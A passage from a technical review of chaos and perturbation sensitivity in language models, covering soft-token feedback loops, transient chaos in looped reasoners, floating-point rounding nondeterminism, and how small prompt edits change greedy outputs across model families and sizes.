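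To find out how the loop stretches a small difference, suppose that a tiny change dx in the input changes each logit by dz_v. The probabilities then change by

dp_v = (p_v/T) · (dz_v − Σ_u p_u dz_u)

so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. This model uses the same table of embeddings for input and output, which makes each logit the product e_v · h, where h is the final hidden state. Therefore dz_v = e_v · dh. Write μ for the average embedding Σ_v p_v e_v. Adding up the embeddings, each multiplied by its change in probability, gives

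dF = (1/T) · C · dh,  C = Σ_v p_v (e_v − μ)(e_v − μ)ᵀ

The matrix C is the covariance of the embeddings, which measures how widely they spread around their average when each counts according to its probability. Finally, dh = J dx, where J is the network's Jacobian. The full derivative is

DF = (1/T) · C · J

Under this formula, the loop multiplies a difference by the inverse temperature, the covariance C of the competing tokens' embeddings, and the network's response. Jones compared the formula with derivatives calculated directly from the program, and they agreed to about 13 digits. For models with a separate output table, C instead measures how input and output embeddings vary together.

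### How Jones identified chaos

To estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent, Jones ran the loop for 300 steps, then ran it for 300 more alongside a copy whose state started 10⁻⁶ away. After each step he recorded the factor by which the gap had changed, then reset the gap to 10⁻⁶ to keep it small enough for the exponent to apply. His estimate is the average logarithm of these factors. He counted a run as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the state did not repeat with any period up to 32 steps.

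He repeated this over a grid of temperatures and steering strengths. Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states halfway through the network, which gives a second way to change the loop. In one grid of 512 by 512 settings, 30 percent were chaotic, with periodic regions between them. Chaos also appeared without steering in most of the models tested.

In a 300-step test, a long transient can look like lasting chaos. Jones therefore extended a random sample of 384 chaotic runs to 100,000 steps; 65 ended in a cycle and the other 319 did not. He also found exponents that were falsely positive in early tests of the largest models, where one part of the calculation used too few digits. In later tests, he compared different twin distances to rule out this error.

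The way the chaos begins is further evidence. As the steering strength changes, a cycle of three steps becomes one of six, then twelve, and so on. In many simple chaotic maps, the distance between successive doublings shrinks each time by a factor that approaches 4.6692, the Feigenbaum constant. The last factor Jones measured was 4.6688, which rounding errors would be unlikely to produce. He also gives computer-checked proofs that three periodic orbits exist, but there is no such proof that any orbit stays chaotic forever.

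### What happens as the temperature falls to zero

The soft-token loop approaches greedy decoding as T falls, because nearly all the probability goes to the top token. The 1/T in the derivative grows, which makes the loop more sensitive, but C shrinks, which makes it less sensitive. A case with only two tokens shows which effect is larger.

Let the tokens have embeddings a and b and probabilities p and 1 − p. The covariance becomes

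C = p(1 − p)(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ

The readout, which turns the hidden state into an averaged embedding, multiplies a difference by p(1 − p)/T, apart from a constant factor for the distance between the embeddings. Here p is the first token's probability, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)) when that token leads by a margin m.

| Margin | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 1.97 | 0.0045 |
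| 1 | 0.197 | 0.0005 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴² |

At T = 1, the margin has little effect on the factor. At T = 0.1, the factor is 2.5 for an exact tie but only about 0.0005 for a margin of 1. At T = 0.01, even a margin of 0.1 suppresses almost any difference, while the factor for a tie rises to 25.

The reason is that p(1 − p)/T is the slope of p as a function of the margin. At every temperature, p rises from 0 to 1 as the margin goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, so the total area under the slope is 1. Lowering the temperature squeezes that area into a narrower, taller peak around the tie. At zero temperature, p jumps from 0 to 1 at the tie, and the slope is zero everywhere else.

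At this peak, the chaotic and near-tie accounts describe the same part of the model at different temperatures. In the soft-token loop, competition between tokens is one of the things that can make differences grow from step to step. In greedy decoding, the only remaining effect of that competition is the token flip at a near tie.

Jones's measurements are consistent with this. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the readout stretched relative differences about 13 times as much per step in chaotic settings as in nearly unsteered ones at the same temperature, while the network's contribution hardly changed. But if the network returned its input unchanged, this model's loop would steadily lower an energy-like quantity, which would make cycles and chaos impossible.

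The chaos does not carry over to greedy decoding as a limiting case. When only the top token is fed back, the next state can take only as many values as there are tokens, so the loop must eventually repeat. In four long series of unsteered runs, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. He proves that the loop settles to a single state at very high temperatures. At low temperatures, he can exclude chaos only for orbits that keep a minimum margin, because an orbit that keeps returning to near ties can still reach the tall peak.

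Some of the cycles that organize the chaotic regions do not exist in greedy decoding. For example, one soft-token cycle alternates between "is" and "it", but greedy feedback never produces this cycle in the range of steering strengths that Jones tested. The cycle depends on feeding back mixtures of "it" with "there" and of "is" with "'s", which greedy decoding eliminates by keeping only the top token.

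### Chaotic states and printed text

The loop feeds back an average, but one can still print the most probable token at each step and compare the texts. Jones started copies of chaotic runs 10⁻¹⁰ away from the originals. At first, the copies printed the same text as the originals while the gap grew at about the rate the Lyapunov exponent predicts. In seven settings, the texts first differed after 10 to 151 steps, at points where no token was much more probable than the others. Both accounts are correct here, since the gap grows exponentially and a near-tie between tokens determines when it changes the text.

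A chaotic state can still produce repeating text. In one steered run at a temperature of about 1.55, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle throughout 2,000 steps. The largest exponent was 0.091 per step, so a small gap between two runs would double about every eight steps. The probabilities never repeated. At the last position of the cycle, for example, the top token was always a double line break, but its probability varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254. Along the line of temperatures that included this run, the text repeated exactly in 65 of 182 chaotic settings.

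Such a run would look periodic to someone reading the text. The probabilities keep changing only because the soft-token loop feeds back the full mixture. Greedy decoding would discard those probabilities and feed back the same seven tokens, so it could not behave this way.

Jones also tested whether chaos makes a run harder to reproduce. He ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped the runs into batches, which slightly alters the rounding.

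| Result | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 192 | 192 |
| States moved more than 1 percent apart | 190 | 10 |
| Text differed within the last 500 steps | 173 | 7 |

When he kept the shapes of the calculations fixed, repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical, so the grouping caused the differences. The chaotic loops also separated at about the time their exponents predicted. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 107 steps to reach 10⁻². An initial gap a million times larger would shorten this by only 46 steps. This logarithmic dependence on the starting gap is the sign of exponential growth, and existing experiments on greedy decoding have been too narrow to test for it.

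Higher precision was needed to tell chaotic loops from periodic ones. In bfloat16, which many models use in practice, nearly all loops of both kinds separated within one or two steps, so quick divergence in a low-precision format is poor evidence of chaos.

Jones's results show that changing the prompt, unlike changing the starting vector, changes the map itself, as changing the constant in the logistic map would. When Jones tried 18 other prompts in place of the base prompt, all of them produced chaos at some settings, but those settings overlapped the base prompt's chaotic settings by between 1 and 37 percent. Many of these prompts were very different from the base prompt, so the figures don't measure the effect of a small edit.

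Jones limits his conclusions to the soft-token loop with a fixed prompt. He does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic in this sense, and he notes that the zero-temperature limit of his loop is greedy decoding with a memory of one token, not ordinary generation with a growing context. The short memory probably does not cause the chaos. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could attend to its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of one, chaos appeared at more than four fifths of the temperatures tested, up from one third. However, this window still had a fixed length, and the loop still fed back mixtures of tokens.

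### Transient chaos in latent reasoning

Another group of models reasons by repeatedly updating a hidden state before answering. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found transient chaos in several of these models, meaning that nearby paths separate for a while but all eventually settle. A double pendulum with friction, for example, swings unpredictably at first but always ends up hanging still.

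The researchers gave each model a fixed problem, such as a Sudoku puzzle or a maze, and varied only the initial hidden state. They sampled initial states from a flat slice through the space of possible states, usually on a 200 by 200 grid, and counted how many updates each needed before the decoded answer stopped changing. Neighbouring states needed similar numbers of updates on easy problems, but on hard ones, slow and fast states formed intricate patterns with more detail at higher magnification, so a very small change in the initial state could greatly delay the answer.

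Lai and colleagues trace the delays to saddle points, states that attract a path from some directions and repel it in others. Two close paths can approach the same saddle and leave on different sides. The researchers decoded states near these points and found almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a route to a dead end. The model had to move away from the mistake before it could reach the solution.

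They also trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of eight equations, using arithmetic with only 0, 1 and 2. Early in training, the model settled on whichever solution was nearest, usually a wrong one, and small differences shrank in every direction. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong solutions became unstable, and the model began to abandon them and find the right one. Positive short-term Lyapunov exponents, a sign of transient chaos, appeared at the same point, but only for the variables that took several steps to work out.

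The result has two limitations. For some models, the patterns became simpler at higher magnification, so they were not fractal at every scale. The researchers also left out slices in which fewer than 90 percent of the starts reached the model's final answer. The remaining data are good evidence of how the time to an answer varies, but they can't show how often a different start leads to a different answer.

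The experiments cover Equilibrium Reasoners, Fixed-Point Reasoning Models, the Tiny Recursive Model, small looped transformers that the researchers trained themselves, and Parcae, a language model with 140 million parameters that they fine-tuned on an arithmetic game. All of these are looped models, which repeatedly apply the same block of layers to a continuous state. None of the tests changed the wording of a prompt or followed greedy text one token at a time. Jones found settling and oscillation over long runs in another looped model, Huginn, but no chaos.

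Transient chaos weakens the objection that greedy decoding can't be chaotic because it must eventually enter a cycle. A system that must eventually settle or repeat can still be highly sensitive beforehand. But paths can separate gradually only if they start from nearby states, and a typed prompt has no nearby states.

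## Whether a prompt edit acts like a rounding error

Two different typed prompts can't be arbitrarily close together, but two runs of the same prompt can differ by tiny amounts because computers round their results. Much of the evidence for chaos comes from these rounding errors, which are the smallest disturbances to a model in practice. That evidence applies to prompt edits only if they disturb the model in a similar way to rounding errors.

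### Where rounding errors come from

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of binary digits. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 23 digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10 and bfloat16 keeps 7. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that spacing, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the 1 is added earlier, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

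A language model adds up thousands of products to get a single number in a single layer, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, attributes changes in this order mainly to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is small, some of the graphics card's cores would sit idle, so the software divides each sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards. Users can't control how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce different rounding errors each time. A common explanation is that the card's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, but when the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit.

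The researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the routines for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention so that each adds numbers in the same order at any batch size. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a test on a smaller model, this method took 42 seconds instead of 26.

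Hardware and number format also affect rounding. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that software libraries choose different routines for different graphics cards, and that the cards' matrix circuits round intermediate results differently. The format determines how much precision each rounding step loses. Du and colleagues compared bfloat16 and FP16 and found that repeated runs matched exactly within each format but differed between formats.

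### How far rounding can change the output

Yuan and colleagues tested four models in each of the three number formats, using 12 hardware settings that combined two types of graphics card, two card counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation across the 12 settings on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy in bfloat16 (points) | Accuracy in FP16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Answer length in bfloat16 (tokens) |
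|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The variation in accuracy looks large partly because the test is small. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although more than 90 percent of its answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

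At one such divergence, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second run, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The first run's probabilities correspond to a logit gap of 0.125, which is the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. A single rounding step in one logit could therefore have closed the gap. Cooper and colleagues also found a median margin of 0.125 at the first differing token in bfloat16.

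The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Yuan and colleagues attribute their greater variation to these long outputs and to the often very small gap between their top two tokens. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, a reasoning model's diverging runs first split after 104 to 208 tokens on average, compared with 65 to 153 for a smaller Llama model not trained for reasoning. These averages don't show the reasoning model splitting sooner, although short answers can only split early.

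### Three graphics cards and a test for exponential growth

Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems, using three generations of Nvidia card. In bfloat16, the models produced different text on at least one pair of cards for between 31 and 100 percent of problems. They then tried LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. LayerCast reduced the share to 0.51 percent or less.

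Their own method, ReproFuse, also calculates in FP32 but fixes the order of additions in the model's matrix multiplications. It removed every divergence in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and left one diverging problem in the twelfth. They traced that case to the first layer's attention, where they had not fixed the order of additions. One card's result differed there by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the difference grew through the later layers until it changed a token that the other cards had chosen by a margin of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. This was the only flip in 381,426 generated tokens.

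They also measured margins at 2.6 million positions. About 1 percent were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 were below 0.001. These shares agree with Felicio's formula, in which the flip rate is proportional to the size of the shift. Ten times more precision gives about one-tenth as many flips, but only exact agreement rules them out.

The results also allow a test that was impossible with the nudges used by Jaca and colleagues, which varied too little in size. Between two of the cards, rounding shifted the gap between the top two tokens by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16 and 0.000018 in FP32, about 3,500 times less. If differences grew by 1 percent per token, those in FP32 would reach the initial bfloat16 size in about 820 tokens. The reasoning model's answers ran to thousands of tokens, so at that rate most of its FP32 runs should also have diverged. But on the AIME problems, all 30 answers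 diverged in bfloat16 and none did with LayerCast.

This is strong evidence against exponential growth from token to token, at least at anything like that rate. It is also relevant to a small change that enters only once, through the prompt, because the cards round differently while processing the prompt and those differences stay in the key-value cache throughout the run. If such differences grew exponentially, the earliest ones would soon dominate those introduced later.

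A simpler model, which assumes a constant risk of a flip per token, fits much better. Cooper and colleagues calculated that risk from the measured margins and shifts, then applied it to the length of the answers. Across cases where between 0.08 and 100 percent of problems diverged, the median prediction was 1.5 times the observed rate.

### The avalanche in the early layers

Within a single pass through the network, tiny differences can still grow very fast. Islam and colleagues studied this growth mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with further tests on GPT-OSS-20B. They moved the input embedding x a distance ε in a direction v and calculated

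D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

where f is the final hidden state. In exact arithmetic, this ratio settles at a fixed value as ε shrinks, because the function is smooth. For the prompt "The capital of France is", that value ranges from 615 in the most sensitive direction to almost zero in the least sensitive. In FP32, they instead found three regimes.

| Regime | Size of nudge in FP32 | Effect on the final hidden state |
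|---|---|---|
| Stable | Below about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ on average | No change, even in the last bit |
| Chaotic | Just above that threshold, for example 10⁻¹⁰ | Rounding dominates, and all directions give similar, very large ratios |
| Signal-dominated | Much larger, for example 0.1 | The most sensitive directions respond most, as the Jacobian predicts |

The boundary between the first two regimes comes from what Islam and colleagues call an avalanche effect. If a nudge is too small to change any stored number, rounding removes it. If it changes even the last digit of one number, the change spreads, because that number enters many sums in the next layer and some of them round differently. The threshold was similar in all 4,096 directions they tested, although the model was far more sensitive in some directions than in others. The threshold therefore depends on how the numbers round, and hardly at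 all on the Jacobian.

They then increased the nudge in tiny steps on 100 general-knowledge questions and 100 harmful requests, or ten of each for GPT-OSS-20B. Most steps did not change the output, so the median ratio of output change to step size was exactly zero. Occasional jumps raised the mean ratio to between 260,000 and 8.8 million.

Those averages make the instability look larger than it is, because they divide each change in the hidden state by an extremely small nudge. The hidden state never moved by more than 0.015, and in three of the four combinations of model and collection it moved by less than 0.0004. If rounding always produces a change of about 0.0001, halving the nudge doubles the ratio without making the model any less stable. In a chaotic system, a difference grows until it is as large as the system allows, but here it stops growing at the level of the rounding noise.

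The jumps also left the margins on these prompts almost unchanged. To see how the jumps could affect the chosen token, Islam and colleagues constructed an input at which the top two tokens nearly tied, then nudged it by up to 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions to form a grid. Neighbouring points gave different tokens about 16 percent of the time, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 separate patches. In a smooth function, a simple border would separate the inputs that favour each token.

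Averaging removes much of this irregularity. A single pass gave a sensitivity of more than 900 in the direction whose true value was 615. Averaging ten passes with tiny random changes to the input lowered the estimate to about 600, and it stayed near there with more passes. The patches therefore come from how the computer runs the model, and the function that the weights define is smooth. The same regimes appeared at larger nudges in bfloat16 and at smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic.

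### The size of a one-token edit

Replacing a token changes its embedding by far more than any of these thresholds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour, counting only the coordinate that differed most. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. A vector's Euclidean length is at least as large as its largest coordinate, so even the closest swap is over 300 million times the threshold of 9 × 10⁻¹¹. BERT-tiny is far smaller than Llama and its embeddings may have a different scale, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 300 million.

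*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measured distances between words and their mistyped versions, and a nudge of 10⁻⁴ was well below the average. The paper treats this comparison as a rough guide, partly because its nudges change every position at once while a substitution changes only one. Jaca and colleagues used nudges of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is near the FP16 rounding limit and about 75 times smaller than BERT-tiny's closest swap.

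A check in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* allows a rough estimate of the point at which the signal overtakes rounding, which Islam and colleagues do not locate. Jones nudged the soft-token loop in 64-bit arithmetic and compared its response with the exact derivative. The error was a few parts in a billion for a nudge of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and grew in inverse proportion as the nudge got smaller. If that trend continues, rounding matches the signal at a nudge of about 10⁻¹⁴. FP32 rounds about 500 million times more coarsely, which moves the point to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, still far below the size of a token swap. The same calculation for bfloat16 gives about 0.3, which is comparable to a token swap. The estimate extrapolates far from one measurement on a small model, but it suggests that an edit stands out clearly from rounding in FP32 and perhaps not in bfloat16.

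Changes in the model's output are easier to compare than distances between embeddings. Liu and Chu found that rewording a question changed the log probability of the correct answer by 2.49 on average, about 40 times the median shift of 0.063 from bfloat16 rounding. They changed whole templates, so a single typo would probably cause a smaller shift. In the models Cooper and colleagues tested, the median margin ranged from 4 to 19, so even a shift of 2.49 would leave most tokens unchanged.

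An edit can also push the output in a consistent direction, whereas rounding is about as likely to help the leading token as to hurt it, and averaging over many runs cancels much of its effect. Adding "not" to a question may change the best answer, and averaging or extra precision should not remove that effect.

### Before and after the first token flip

An edited word stays in the context, while a rounding error occurs in one calculation and may not recur. For example, if a server is busy for only part of a run, the changed batch size affects rounding only during that part. The slightly altered results stay in the cache afterward.

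Within one pass, a small change to the input can still act like a rounding error. *TTrace* (2025), a method for finding bugs in distributed training, makes small changes to a model's input to estimate how large its rounding errors should be. The estimates captured the behaviour of the actual errors in networks of up to 128 layers. This works because the layers respond smoothly to small changes. The result supports using rounding as a substitute for a very small input change, but swapping a token is a much larger change.

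Once a rounding error changes an output token, it acts much like a prompt edit, because the two runs now have different tokens in their contexts. From then on, a rounding experiment also measures the effect of a one-token edit at the end of the context.

Rounding experiments can therefore show that one changed token is enough to make the rest of a text diverge. However, they test a narrow kind of change, because rounding usually swaps two tokens that the model rated almost equally likely, while a typo in the middle of a prompt may be a string the model would almost never have produced. These experiments also can't show how often a prompt edit flips an output token, or how early the first flip occurs. At most they suggest a lower limit on how often it happens, since an edit that shifts the logits more than rounding does should usually flip at least as many near ties.

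### Exact reproducibility does not remove sensitivity to wording

Exact reproducibility means that the same prompt always gives the same output, but a slightly different prompt can still give a very different output. Similarly, a computer that runs the logistic map from 0.3 gives the same numbers every time, yet starting from 0.300001 soon produces very different numbers.

Cooper and colleagues found a clear example by accident. The chat template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so when their tests ran past midnight, runs that should have been identical received different dates. Outputs then differed between cards on up to 37.6 percent of problems that would otherwise have matched, both with and without ReproFuse. After they fixed the date for all their reported experiments, ReproFuse gave identical text for this model on every problem, so rounding can't explain the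 earlier differences under ReproFuse.

The date is irrelevant to a mathematics problem, so this is good evidence that irrelevant edits can change greedy output even when the arithmetic is reproducible. But Cooper and colleagues did not design this as a test of edits. The percentage depends on how many of the compared runs fell on different days, so the rate among prompts whose date changed may be higher.

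Reproducible arithmetic makes the effect of an edit easier to measure. In bfloat16, up to 25 percent of repeated runs on the same card differed without any edit because the batches varied. An edit that lengthens the prompt can also change the shapes of the calculations, and therefore the rounding. A study of prompt edits in a 16-bit format should therefore rerun the unedited prompts at several batch sizes to measure how much divergence rounding alone causes. It could instead run both versions in FP32, where rounding makes so few outputs diverge that the edit would account for nearly all the differences.

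## Whether sensitivity depends on model family, size and training

Models differ in how often rounding changes their output. Du and colleagues tested six models from four families, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Switching between two number formats changed the text for 49 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and problem set. Du and colleagues suspect that numerical stability during training plays a part.

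Ideally, researchers would test sensitivity to prompt edits separately, by making the same small edits to the prompts of models that differ only in size or training, decoding greedily, and recording the first-divergence time. Few studies come close. The closest use models with downloadable weights, and most of them measure something other than changed tokens.

### One-character edits to coding prompts

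Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) ran the closest test of this question in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. They used 108 programming tasks in five languages, each with one check that the program works and another that it avoids a particular security flaw. They made 18 edits for every token in a prompt, of which six replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six swapped the whole token for one with a similar embedding. The prompts average 100 to 146 tokens, so a typical task had around 2,000 edited versions.

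The main comparison covers CodeLlama (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion), all at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. In all three, a one-character edit to the prompt could change the output from a working program to a failing one, or from a secure program to a vulnerable one. For example, when "otherwise," in one task description became "otherwiseV", DeepSeek-Coder left out a check on where an archive's files would end up. The edits did more harm than good, especially in CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder's scores fell the least and were also the highest on the unedited prompts.

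To examine the effect of size, Sternfeld and colleagues added gpt-oss (120 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion). The larger model tended to be more vulnerable. They conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more robust, and cite an earlier study that found the same when measuring whether programs work.

However, these two models differ in much more than size. They come from different developers, and their shares of harmful edits are based on different programs, because an edit can only do harm on a task that the model passed to begin with. Sometimes there are very few such programs. In C++, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 3 of 21 tasks (14.3 percent) both correctly and securely, and in Go, gpt-oss solved 2 of 19 (10.5 percent). The parameter count can also mislead, because Qwen3-Coder (30B-A3B) uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token.

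Rounding adds some noise. When Sternfeld and colleagues ran each unedited prompt three times on the three main models, the test results disagreed in 2 of 324 cases. If that instability were spread evenly over all tasks, it would change about eight outcomes in 2,000 edited runs, which is close to the ten changes at which one of their measures counts a task as affected. The changes caused by rounding probably cluster in a few tasks with near ties, but the average share of harmful edits, on which Qwen3-Coder does best, is still the safer measure.

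Because the study counts test results, it misses prompt edits that changed a program without affecting the tests. A model could look robust because its text seldom changed, or because its rewritten programs still worked. Edits near the middle of the coding prompts did the most harm on average, whereas late changes mattered most in the experiment with strings of zeros.

### Six kinds of edit in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

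*How Perturbations Propagate* compares the models' output text directly. The researchers took 300 passages from Wikipedia and edited them in six ways: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms, and shuffled tokens within one stretch of text. They ran the original and edited passages through four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, none larger than about 1.5 billion parameters. They defined output divergence as

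D(y, ŷ) = edit distance(y, ŷ) / max(|y|, |ŷ|)

where y and ŷ are the outputs for the original and the edited passage, and |y| is the length of y. The table shows the average divergence when they replaced 5 or 30 percent of the tokens, either at random or with HotFlip, which searches for damaging replacements.

| Model | Random, 5% | HotFlip, 5% | Random, 30% | HotFlip, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
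| GPT-2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Random replacement of 5 percent of the tokens gave a divergence of 0.18 in all six models. GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, yet the divergence from random replacements differed by no more than 0.01 between the two. The kind of edit mattered far more than model size. In the smallest GPT-2, at a rate of 5 percent, divergence ranged from 0.11 for shuffling to 0.54 for random characters, with synonyms at 0.13.

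The paper does not state how the models chose their output tokens, but the spread of the results suggests that they may have predicted each next token of a fixed text instead of continuing from their own output. Once two greedy runs diverge, most of their later tokens usually differ, so some pairs should score near 0 and others near 1. If one pair in five scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.18 and the standard deviation 0.36. The reported standard deviation is only about 0.09, so nearly every passage changed by a modest amount. Predicting a fixed text would explain this, because a changed prediction would never enter the context. If the models did this, the figures measure how often an edited context changes a single choice, and they can't show whether the changes compound differently in larger models.

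### Different tokenizers

The same text edit can change a larger share of one model's tokens than another's. If tokens average four or five characters, changing 5 percent of characters at random affects about a fifth of the tokens. This probably explains much of the gap between the effects of character edits and token edits in GPT-2. Differences in tokenization also complicate comparisons between families. Qwen3-Coder's tokenizer splits the coding prompts of Sternfeld and colleagues into 13 to 18 percent fewer tokens than CodeLlama's does, so a one-character edit alters a larger share of its input. Qwen3-Coder was still the most robust of the three models.

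Measures of prediction quality have a similar problem. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, the average loss per token on unedited text was 0.592 higher for the GPT-2 models than for the Qwen2.5 models (lower loss means better prediction). Replacing 5 percent of the tokens narrowed the gap to 0.438, so GPT-2's loss rose by 0.154 less than Qwen2.5's. Even this comparison of increases is uncertain, because one token covers a different amount of text in each family. The differences in output divergence were small and inconsistent. At the 5 percent edit rate, GPT-2's divergence was 0.043 higher for character edits and typos but 0.033 lower for synonyms.

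*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a more consistent ranking among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, based on how far typing errors divert the attention weights inside the network. Qwen3.5 had the largest diversion, followed by Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1, for both kinds of typing error and at all three severities. Vocabulary size doesn't explain the ranking. Llama's vocabulary is about four times the size of Mistral's and Gemma's is about eight times (256,000 tokens), yet Llama had a smaller diversion than Mistral and Gemma a larger one. The paper suggests that the languages in a tokenizer's training text and the tokenizer's rules for joining characters may matter more.

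Qwen3.5 also lost a lot of accuracy on mathematics problems when letters were out of order, which fits its high diversion. But attention weights can change without changing the top token, so the ranking does not measure greedy divergence. Larger models were no more robust in the partial token experiments by Xu and colleagues either.

### Larger models in the soft-token loop

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* covers the widest range of sizes, with fifteen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Jones ran them in the soft-token loop, which feeds back an average of token embeddings. Without steering, the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models damped a change in the fed-back vector more strongly than the smaller ones. The trend had exceptions within those families and did not hold in OLMo-2.

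Jones attributes the damping to the growth of the hidden state vector, which gets longer from layer to layer. A difference between two states usually grows as well. It grows roughly in proportion to the state in Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but far less than the state in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. If, for example, the state grew by 5 percent per layer and the difference by 2 percent, then after 80 layers the difference would be only a tenth as large relative to the state as at the start. The final normalization rescales the state, so the effect on the logits depends on this relative difference.

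Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at more temperatures than Qwen2.5-7B. Jones tested both models at 48 temperatures with each of eight prompts. The 14B model was chaotic at 9 to 17 of the temperatures, depending on the prompt, and the 7B model at 0 to 7.

These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the loop's derivative, (1/T) · C · J. The damping comes from the network's response J, but chaos also depends on the temperature T and on C, the spread of the competing tokens' embeddings. The 14-billion-parameter model concentrates its probability more sharply on one token. It became chaotic at and above the temperature where that probability begins to spread, because the spreading makes C large. A network can therefore damp differences well and still be chaotic at many temperatures. Damping also does not increase steadily with size, so the 14-billion-parameter model does not necessarily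 damp more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Large models were sometimes chaotic too. With steering, 20.8 percent of the settings in one scan of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, but Jones confirmed chaos at only 6 of 1,024 settings in Qwen2.5-72B. A Qwen3.5 model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time settled down where ordinary models of 4 and 9 billion parameters in the same family were chaotic.

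Stronger damping in this loop could go with either more or less sensitivity to prompt edits under greedy decoding, because Jones changed the newest input and kept the prompt fixed. A sharper distribution means wider margins, and a smaller shift in the logits flips fewer tokens, which would make large models less sensitive. But if the final state depends little on the newest token, it must depend more on something else, such as the prompt, which would make them more sensitive.

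### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank positions, predicts a token for each, and first fills in the positions where its confidence is highest, so decoding determines the order in which positions are filled as well as the tokens. In *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with the left-to-right model Qwen3-8B. They wrote eight versions of an instruction that differ only in individual words or characters, and used each with GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They decoded deterministically on a single graphics card, one problem at a time.

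| Model and decoding | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts (points) | Best minus worst prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
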